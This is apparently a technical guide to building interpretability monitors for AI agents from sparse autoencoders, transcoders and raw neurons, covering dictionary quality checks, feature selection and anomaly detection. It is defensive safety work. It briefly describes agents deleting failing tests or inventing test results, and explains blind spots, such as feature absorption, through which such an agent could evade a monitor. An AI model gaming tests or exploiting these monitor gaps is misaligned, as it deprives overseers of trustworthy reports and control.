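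Training takes much more compute, since a model with 26 layers needs 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 sets of decoder directions instead of 26. Running the monitor doesn't have to take more compute, because feature values depend only on the encoders.

A more serious problem is that a cross-layer transcoder may skip steps that the model takes. It can predict the output of layer 12 directly from a feature at layer 5, even if layer 12 computed that output from the output of layer 11. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for signs of this in two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on its decoder directions for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't match the model's computation.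 The evidence is fairly weak, because a feature that summarises the work of several layers should resemble a single neuron less even if it is accurate.

### What transcoders leave out

None of these transcoders replaces attention, the only step that moves information between tokens, so Dunefsky and colleagues analyze it separately. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. To find how much an earlier token contributes to a feature through one head, they multiply the head's weight on that token by the dot product of the feature's encoder row and the vector that the head copies from the token. This shows where the information came from, but not why the head gave that token the weight it did.

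The gap matters most for agents on long tasks. An agent at its fortieth step might attend to a remark about grading in its instructions and then change its plan. Transcoder features could show how the MLP layers processed the remark after attention retrieved it, but not why the agent attended to it.

| | SAE on the residual stream | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
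| Rebuilds | The activation at one point | One MLP layer's output, from its input | All MLP layers' outputs, from features at the same or earlier layers |
| An active feature suggests | The stream contains this pattern | The layer is responding to this pattern | One layer detects the pattern, and that layer or later ones act on it |
| Best suited to | Watching for a state, such as awareness of a test | Watching for a step, or explaining an alarm within a few layers | Explaining an alarm across the whole model |
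| Can miss | How the model produced the pattern | Attention, and information the layer ignores | Attention, and intermediate steps |
| Training | One dictionary per point watched | One dictionary per layer watched | All layers together, with many more decoder weights |

An SAE on the residual stream looks like the better default for raising alarms, since a monitor usually has to detect whether a state is present, not which layer produced it. Transcoders become more useful when someone has to explain an alarm. This conclusion is based on how the dictionaries work, not on a direct test of the three as monitors.

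### Transcoder features that are really neurons

An MLP layer already resembles a transcoder. Each neuron has a value at each token, and the layer adds that value times a fixed vector, the neuron's column of W_out. Researchers train transcoders because they believe that neurons are too polysemantic to interpret and that too many are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and they trace computations directly through the neurons.

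Shabalin and Piotrowski then studied what transcoders add, using 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The language models have gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's value is the product of two values computed from the residual stream. A neuron can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and they count the two signs as separate units.

The researchers call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder row and decoder direction both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron, where 1 means identical directions and unrelated directions score close to 0 in a space with so many dimensions. These features are a minority of each dictionary but fire over ten times as often as the others. In the late layers of the Gemma models, their share of all feature activations rises from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter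 model to 83% in the 27-billion one. They are rare in early layers. The share also depends on training, since it was only 13% to 25% in the researchers' own TopK transcoders, which were trained on a late layer of Gemma 3 4B.

The other features are less stable. The researchers trained pairs of these TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, then counted the features in one that had a close match in the other:

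| Features in the dictionary | Features with a match in the other run | Of these, neuron features | Share of activations from matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Even in the widest transcoder, which had a million features, only about 2% of the features had a match. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting the two signs separately, so the transcoder found barely more stable units than the model already had. Many of the remaining features had hardly moved from their random starting directions.

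Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. So most features helped predict the layer's output without imitating how the layer computes it.

This is a strong case against treating every transcoder feature as part of the model's mechanism, but a feature may also lack a close match because two runs divided the same concept differently. JumpReLU transcoders also had a substantial number of stable features that were not neuron features, and the researchers didn't study what these were. For detection, a feature doesn't have to be part of the mechanism as long as it fires when the behaviour occurs. The instability is still a practical problem, because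 a developer who retrains a dictionary may lose the features the monitor used and have to choose and test new ones.

Transcoders also did better than neurons at detecting narrow concepts. The researchers chose 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the feature or neuron that best detected each one. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Yet the neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.988 on the same phrases. A neuron can therefore separate the test examples almost perfectly but respond most strongly to unrelated text, which would cause false alarms in a monitor that reads millions of texts.

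In another case, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons when translating the Russian word for "red". Transcoder features each combined two to four neurons, and some of these features responded only to red. Detecting a rare, specific kind of misbehaviour could well require features this narrow.

### Are most neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had wrongly taken polysemantic neurons as evidence of superposition. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, because it also responds to fox faces and pointed flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

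His alternative explanation is that neurons come to respond to additional, related inputs during training. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. A researcher who saw only the final examples might think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

Cammarata's evidence for current language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these estimates depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and what counts as one job.

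In 2023, his project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Zvi points out that 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable. The Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random GPT-2 XL neurons with modern tools and found one main meaning in about 70%. Since the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools or looser criteria, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

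Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2024 transcoder paper, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. That objection applies equally to SAE and transcoder features, which is a reason for caution about any monitor that reads features one at a time.

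Goodfire's follow-up in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addressed some of the vagueness. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLP blocks and sends each token through a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these blocks' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. The team had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which made the task easy. A monitor has to distinguish much more similar texts, such as those of an agent that deletes a failing test and one that repairs it.

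### Using neurons as the feature stream

If most neurons are readable, a monitor could use their values as its feature stream. The developer would record each neuron's value at each token, split it by sign, and set small values to zero. The developer would not need to train a dictionary, so the features would not vary between training runs. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the layer's output, so the only reconstruction error would come from setting small values to zero.

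Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only an MLP layer's strongest neurons does little harm if a small trained correction makes up for the discarded ones. With this correction, the strongest neurons changed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did when each replaced the layer, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Neurons also matched or beat transcoders from eight sets at classifying texts in 113 standard tasks. They could be especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which include most open frontier models. These models have so many neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on them at all.

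The threshold needs care, however. In automated tests, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations but clearly less so over their full range. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But an alarm that fired whenever a single neuron exceeded its 97th percentile would flag 3% of tokens, which is far too many.

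A neuron can also be easy to interpret but a poor detector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single meaning, but a monitor that used it to detect password cracking would also flag text about the Gospel's author.

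In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose each neuron by its description, the passages that activated it most and its effects on the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This makes them a cheap first monitor for a behaviour that has no labelled examples yet, and a baseline for judging whether a learned dictionary is worth the money to train.

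## Obtaining a dictionary and checking it

A developer may not have to train a dictionary, because several groups have released theirs for open-weight models. But a dictionary only works reliably on the model and layer whose activations it was trained on, so a developer's options usually depend on the model.

### Ready-made dictionaries

Gemma Scope 2 is one of the broadest suites of dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues trained them for Gemma 3 models of five sizes, the smallest with 270 million parameters. Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and skip transcoders, each with about 16,000 or 262,000 features. Four layers in each model, spread from a quarter to 85% of the way through, have a wider choice of dictionaries, including residual-stream SAEs with a million features. To find features connected to a behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope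 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs at selected layers, with 262,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used open transcoders for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for the chat versions of three smaller Qwen3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, including mixture-of-experts models. Qwen lists 81,920 features for its Qwen3.5-27B dictionary.

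The largest of these models with open SAEs is DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced two SAEs for it, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics.

A developer whose model is closed or newer than these suites has to train a dictionary. A heavily fine-tuned open model may also require a new one, though it makes sense to test the existing dictionary first.

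### Why the training text matters

A dictionary can hold only a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce the average error most. Suppose a feature for tampering with tests reduces the squared error by 4 each time it fires, but fires on only one in a million tokens of web text. Its average reduction is 0.000004. A feature that reduces the error by only 0.1 but fires on one token in a thousand has an average reduction of 0.0001, which is 25 times as much, so training would favour it. In logs from coding agents, the tampering feature might fire on one token in 10,000. Its average reduction would then be 0.0004, and training would favour it instead.

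McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text like Gemma 3's training data, then fine-tuned the ones for the chat models on Gemma's answers to prompts from two public collections of conversations. Neither collection consists of agent logs, so a monitor for agents might lack features it needs.

Goodfire trained its R1 dictionaries on reasoning text and found features for behaviours such as backtracking. It also found that the active features differed strongly between the prompt, the thinking trace and the answer, though the stock phrases that open R1's traces resembled the prompt in this respect. A dictionary that reconstructs questions and answers well could therefore do badly on the reasoning in between.

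Researchers don't always train SAEs on text that matches the task they are studying. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) studied how a model solves mathematics problems and trained its SAEs on 103,000 of them. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) also studied reasoning, but trained its SAEs for Qwen3 on general pretraining text cut into fixed-length chunks. Such text is convenient, but it makes features for long chains of thought less likely to form.

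Continuing to train an open dictionary on the new text, as McDougall and colleagues did for their chat models, takes less compute than training one from scratch, but it can make the dictionary worse on other text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an individual's upload, includes SAEs trained on 50 million tokens of code and the same SAEs after 60 million more. On the uploader's own measure, the penalty for reconstructing thinking text is 8.5% with the earlier version and 16% with the later one. This is weak evidence, but training on a mixture of agent logs, reasoning and ordinary text seems safer than training on logs alone.

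### Reconstruction error and prediction loss

The usual measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, so a dictionary that always outputs this average scores 1 and a perfect one scores 0. For a transcoder, the MLP layer's output replaces x. The FVU was about 0.3 for the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues compared, and at most 0.35 for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

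At these values, a monitor could miss a lot. If an activation's squared distance from the average is 100, a concept present with strength 2 accounts for 2² = 4 of it, or 4%. An error of 30% could contain this signal and several others of the same size. When FVU is high, seeing no concerning features active is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

FVU weights every part of the activation equally, while the increase in prediction loss shows whether the model relied on what the reconstruction leaves out. In the comparison of widths, the loss increased by 0.24 to 0.37. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the model gave the correct next token fell by 21% to 31% on (geometric) average.

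Some papers report "loss recovered" instead, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as:

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 12.5, the dictionary recovers 97% of the loss. That percentage is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much, so the increase of 0.3 over the normal loss is more informative.

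The two checks can give different results. McDougall and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs consistently increased loss more than MLP and attention SAEs did, although their FVUs were roughly comparable. This is probably because replacing the residual stream disturbs everything the model has computed so far, while replacing one layer's output disturbs only that layer's contribution.

Both measurements used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, drawn from the same kind of text as the training data. A developer should repeat them on agent logs, with separate results for prompts, reasoning and tool output. Even then, an error that occurs only when the agent cheats will barely change an average over all tokens.

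### Dead and dense features

Dead features raise no false alarms, but they waste dictionary space that could have held useful features. They make up about 65% of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary but only 7% of the GPT-4 one.

The number of features that never fire depends on the sample. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of one million. A developer who deletes features that did not fire in a short test on web text might delete those that respond to rare misbehaviour.

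Dense features fire too often, on more than a tenth of tokens. McDougall and colleagues penalized frequent firing during training and found no dense features in a test on 50,000 passages.

A limit of a tenth is far too lenient for a monitor that reads long trajectories. A feature that fires independently on one token in 1,000 will fire at least once in 63% of 1,000-token texts. Raising an alarm whenever this feature fires would be useless, though a high threshold on the feature's value might still work.

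### Agreement between seeds

Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did, even at equal sparsity.

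Features that reappear across training runs seem to be the more important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely a similar version of each feature was to appear in another training run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms.

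This is only partly reassuring, because a feature for rare misbehaviour might also fire too seldom to be stable. But an unstable feature may still reflect something the model represents. Suppose a model represents something in a plane, and one run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No direction in the first run has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any in the second, so a test that requires 0.8 would find no match, even though both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of agreement between groups of features whose members did not match individually.

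A monitor should therefore depend on single features as little as possible. Developers can test this dependence by building the same monitor on dictionaries from two seeds and comparing how many known cases each version catches. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers, so its users can run this test without training anything.

### Feature splitting

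Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of punctuation:

1. A small dictionary has one feature that fires on all punctuation marks.
2. A larger dictionary has room for separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, which reconstruct each case more accurately.
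3. Between them, these features cover the same cases, so the general feature may disappear.

Someone who finds only the comma feature would then miss the rest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

To detect whether a concept is split across several features, researchers train a classifier on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding the second feature improves the classifier a lot, the concept is probably split between the two. Splitting does little harm once the developer has found all the features involved, because the monitor can use them together.

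### Feature absorption

Absorption, as with the "Lily" feature, is harder to notice because a general feature still exists and appears to work. Chanin and colleagues use the example of the concept "starts with S" and the word "short". Let the perpendicular unit vectors p and c be the directions for "starts with S" and "short". If we ignore everything else, the activation is p at a word like "snake" and p + c at "short".

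1. The readable solution has one feature for p and one for c. At "short", both fire with a value of 1.
2. The dictionary can instead turn the second feature's direction into (p + c)/√2. This feature alone then reconstructs "short" exactly, with a value of √2, or about 1.41.
3. The general feature now has to stay silent at "short", or the reconstruction would contain p twice. Its encoder row becomes p − c, which gives 1 at "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 at "short".

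| Solution | "Starts with S" at "snake" | "Starts with S" at "short" | "Short" at "short" | L1 penalty at "short" (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but absorption has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four exactly when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only if another did.

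The same thing happened in a real dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. A feature that appeared to detect words starting with S did not fire on "short", but a feature for the word "short" did. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for "starts with S" as the first feature's direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Once the researchers had taken out the part of the feature that pointed along the probe, removing the rest had no significant effect.

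If a narrower feature activates in this way instead of the monitor's deception feature when an agent invents test results, lowering the deception feature's threshold won't help, because its value in these cases is zero. The missed cases are all of the same kind, so an agent that tends to invent test results could evade the monitor every time.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains how SAEBench measures absorption using the first letters of tokens. A linear probe learns to recognise a letter, and the test then finds tokens that the probe classifies correctly but the letter's main features miss. If another feature fires on such a token and contributes enough along the probe's direction, the test counts the token as a case of absorption. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature fires on seven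 of ten cases and other features take over the remaining three, so recall is 70% and the raw absorption score is 30%.

A developer can adapt this test to misbehaviour by training a probe on labelled examples and adding the absorbing features to the monitor. This method will only find the kinds of misbehaviour that the examples include.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and concluded that changing the width or sparsity wouldn't solve it. First-letter features tended to be precise but miss many cases in dictionaries with a low L0, and to catch more cases but be less precise in those with a high L0. None matched a linear probe. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse in wider dictionaries, though only slightly with Matryoshka training. Gemma Scope 2 is a better starting point because it uses a version of that training, but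 its users should still test for absorption.

### What the benchmarks measure

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare over 200 SAEs of seven types, mostly on Gemma 2 2B. Besides loss recovered and absorption, it tests:

- **Sparse probing:** how well a classifier can detect a known concept from a few features.
- **Automated interpretability:** whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict where it fires.
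- **RAVEL:** whether editing features can change one fact and leave related ones alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology without harming other abilities.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether removing a few features corrects a biased classifier, for example one that confuses profession with gender.
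- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether removing one concept's features leaves classifiers for other concepts intact.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at typical values of L0, despite reconstructing activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK. Plain ReLU SAEs generally did worst. No value of L0 was best on every test, but Karvonen and colleagues consider 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise.

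Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, then tested six SAEBench evaluations of overall quality. He first ran each five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single-run scores that is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
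| Sparse probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, removing 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, even though a trained SAE should score higher than an untrained one. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs a little, since SCR and TPP were two of the five tests on which they scored best. Their lower absorption is a stronger argument, though Chanin did not audit that test.

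The artificial data came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which builds activations out of 16,384 known features. One type of SAE, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the interference between features, without learning the features themselves. Sparse probing tracked the true quality of SAEs fairly well but could hardly separate the good ones. For nearly every trained SAE, probes using 16 SAE features detected single known features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' directions matched the true ones to quite different degrees.

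Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several tests, a different variant scored best for each seed. Small differences in score between published dictionaries are therefore a poor reason to choose one over another.

Dictionaries with better benchmark scores aren't reliably more useful in practice either. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Anton Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. He also cites work in which classifiers on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes. None of the SAEBench tests described here involves finding a few bad steps in a long agent log. The benchmarks seem useful for rejecting a broken dictionary, but a developer choosing between two decent ones should test them on the monitor's own task.

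Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer a check that needs little compute and no text. They calculate which tokens each feature makes more likely and test whether these form a coherent group. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 dictionaries passed, though this depends on the thresholds they chose. Removing a feature that passed changed the model's score for its top token more than removing a comparable feature that failed, in 88% to 100% of pairs across the layers they tested in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A feature that fails the check could still be useful for monitoring. The pass rate was lower in Gemma's middle layers, where a monitor for intentions would probably go, and a feature for deception doesn't have to make any particular word more likely.

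### A checklist for accepting a dictionary

McDougall and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality, so the list below relies mostly on comparisons rather than fixed pass marks.

1. **Text:** Collect trajectories like those the monitor will read, including known misbehaviour, and keep them out of the dictionary's training data.
2. **Reconstruction:** Compare FVU and the increase in prediction loss on these trajectories with the values on ordinary text. If the reasoning or tool calls come out much worse, continue training on similar text.
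3. **Firing rates:** Check that each candidate feature fires on some known cases and stays silent, or at least weak, in most harmless trajectories.
4. **Splitting and absorption:** Train a linear probe for the behaviour and inspect every case that it catches while the candidate features are silent.
5. **Seeds:** Rebuild the monitor on a dictionary from another seed. It should catch about the same cases.
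6. **Random baseline:** Rebuild it on a dictionary with random features. If this works as well, the trained dictionary adds nothing.

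## Choosing the features to watch and testing what they mean

A monitor for one kind of misbehaviour may need only a few dozen of a dictionary's features. A developer can search the features' labels, compare feature values on two collections of text, or rank the features on labelled examples. A developer can also choose no features in advance and flag any unusual pattern. With the first three methods, the main risk is that a chosen feature responds to words that usually accompany the behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself. Researchers have tested "reasoning features" closely for this problem.

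### How automatic labels work

Reading the texts behind 65,000 features by hand would take far too long, so a language model usually writes the labels. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) use a common procedure in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*:

1. They collect the passages on which a feature has its highest values.
2. A language model, here GPT-3.5-turbo, reads the passages and writes a short description of the feature.
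3. The language model then uses the description to predict the feature's value at each token.
4. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

Suppose a feature has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 7, 2 and 0 on the eight tokens of "The test fails so I delete it." A model given the label "tampering with tests" might predict 10 at "delete" and 0 elsewhere, and these predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the actual values. But the label "the word delete" leads to the same predictions and the same score. Only other passages can show which label is better, such as one in which an agent deletes a temporary file. A developer should therefore score a label on harmless passages that resemble the labeled behavior, as well as on the feature's strongest examples.

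Scores can also be very low. For Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, the average score was 0.056 for 50 features from runs with a chain of thought and −0.013 for 50 features from runs without one. The best score was about 0.6, but a typical label predicted almost nothing. Newer language models probably write better labels than GPT-3.5-turbo. The 95% accuracy of Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions isn't comparable to these scores, because it doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires at each token.

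A label can also describe what a feature does to the model's output. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, strengthened and weakened each feature while a model was generating text, then asked GPT-4o to describe how the text changed. Such a label is useful for steering, but monitoring depends on what makes the feature fire, which may be different. Either kind of label is useful for finding candidate features but is weak evidence that they can be trusted.

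### Contrastive pairs and Cohen's d

Contrastive selection doesn't need labels for the features. The developer collects one set of texts that contain the behaviour and one that don't, reduces each feature to one value per text (usually its maximum), and ranks the features by how much the two sets differ. A common measure of the difference is Cohen's d:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

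Here m₁ and m₀ are the feature's average values in texts with and without the behaviour, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts. Dividing by s makes features with different scales comparable. If the averages are 3.0 and 1.8 and s is 1.5, d is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect.

An effect that is large by this convention is still weak for a monitor. If both sets of values follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71, and a threshold that flags 5% of harmless texts would catch only 20% of the harmful ones. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for real features in one test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, where their top 100 features had an average d of 0.83 and an average AUROC of 0.667.

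With so many features, some will also differ by chance. If a developer tests 16,384 irrelevant features at the 1% significance level, about 164 will pass. Ma and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of features tested.

The correction doesn't help if the two sets differ in some irrelevant way, such as topic or style. Ma and colleagues selected reasoning features twice, once using difficult mathematics problems and once using questions on many subjects. In six comparisons across two Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 features had only 11 to 32 in common. Most of the features that contrastive selection found were apparently specific to the collection of texts used.

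### Ranking features on labelled examples

A developer can reduce this problem by labelling individual trajectories from the same set of tasks. If an agent attempts the same coding task 50 times and cheats in ten attempts, the topic is the same throughout, so the features that separate the ten from the other 40 are more likely to concern cheating. However, someone has to find and label real cases, which may be scarce.

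The choice of measure matters too. The frequency ratio that Ma and colleagues tried as an alternative to Cohen's d compares how often a feature passes a fixed threshold:

(share of texts with the behaviour + 0.01) / (share of texts without it + 0.01)

A feature that fires in 20% of bad trajectories and 1% of harmless ones scores 0.21 / 0.02 = 10.5. A feature that fires in 90% of bad trajectories and 45% of harmless ones scores about 2, although it catches far more of the bad ones. The ratio favours features that rarely cause false alarms. In practice, Ma and colleagues got largely the same features from the frequency ratio, AUROC and Cohen's d, though they tested this on only one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

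They also discarded every feature with an AUROC below 0.6. This is reasonable for studying reasoning but would be a mistake for a monitor. A feature that fires in 15% of bad trajectories and never in harmless ones has an AUROC of only 0.575 (counting ties as half), yet it would make an excellent alarm alongside others. Ranking features by the share of bad trajectories they catch at a very low false-positive rate seems better for a monitor. The developer should then measure the chosen features on new examples, because the best of 16,384 features will rank first partly by luck.

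### Flagging unusual patterns without choosing features

All these methods look for behaviours that the developer has thought of. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, instead model how features behave on safe text and flag departures from it. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Record the residual-stream activation at the last token of each safe response, and convert it to feature values with an SAE.
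2. Group the responses into clusters with similar feature values, and calculate each cluster's average.
3. Keep only the features that fire most often across all the safe responses. One such set contains 200 features out of about 16,000.
4. For a new response, find the nearest cluster and add up the absolute differences between the response's values and the cluster's averages on the features kept.
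5. Flag the response if the total exceeds a threshold.

If a cluster's averages on three features are 2, 0 and 1, a response with values 2.2, 0 and 0.9 scores 0.3. A response with values 0, 3 and 1 scores 5, even though no one has judged any of the three features dangerous.

The researchers attribute the method's success to local sparsity, which means that similar responses mostly use the same few features. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, 22 dimensions were enough to capture 90% of the variation within a typical cluster, measured on the features that fired most often there. If safe responses could vary freely in 16,000 dimensions, the method wouldn't work, because every new response would be far from the others.

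They tested the method on requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks, using about 206,000 safe examples per model. The table compares it with a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. The last two columns show the results after adding harmless text from two sources that were absent from the safe examples, first without a correction and then with one.

| Model | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | Linear probe, same rate | AUROC with new harmless text | After correction |
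|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 29% | 88% | 0.265 | 0.986 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 68% | 96% | 0.522 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 46% | 91% | 0.712 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 43% | 96% | 0.386 | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 54% | 95% | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 26% | 94% | 0.454 | 0.962 |

The AUROCs on familiar text look good for a method fitted without unsafe examples, but at a 5% false-positive rate it misses between a third and three quarters of the unsafe responses. A more elaborate version fits a separate set of features and a small adjustment of the SAE to each cluster. It catches more of the unsafe responses on most of the models, for example 64% on Gemma 4 26B and 72% on GPT-oss 20B.

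The drop on new harmless text is a bigger problem. In three of the six models the AUROC was below 0.5, which means the harmless texts tended to score as more suspicious than the unsafe ones. The correction rescales the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. This works very well, but needing examples of both kinds removes much of the method's original advantage.

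The evidence for the researchers' explanation is also mixed. Limiting the score to frequent features helped a lot on the two largest models, raising AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss 20B. But choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster, which local sparsity would seem to favour, lowered the average AUROC on the five larger models from 0.904 to 0.790. A Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model, averaged 0.903 using the raw activations without any SAE.

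The method reads only the last token of a response, so for an agent it would have to run at many points along the trajectory. It would probably be most useful as a second monitor for misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. A person would check a few of the strangest cases, because "unusual" is too broad a category to justify stopping an agent automatically.
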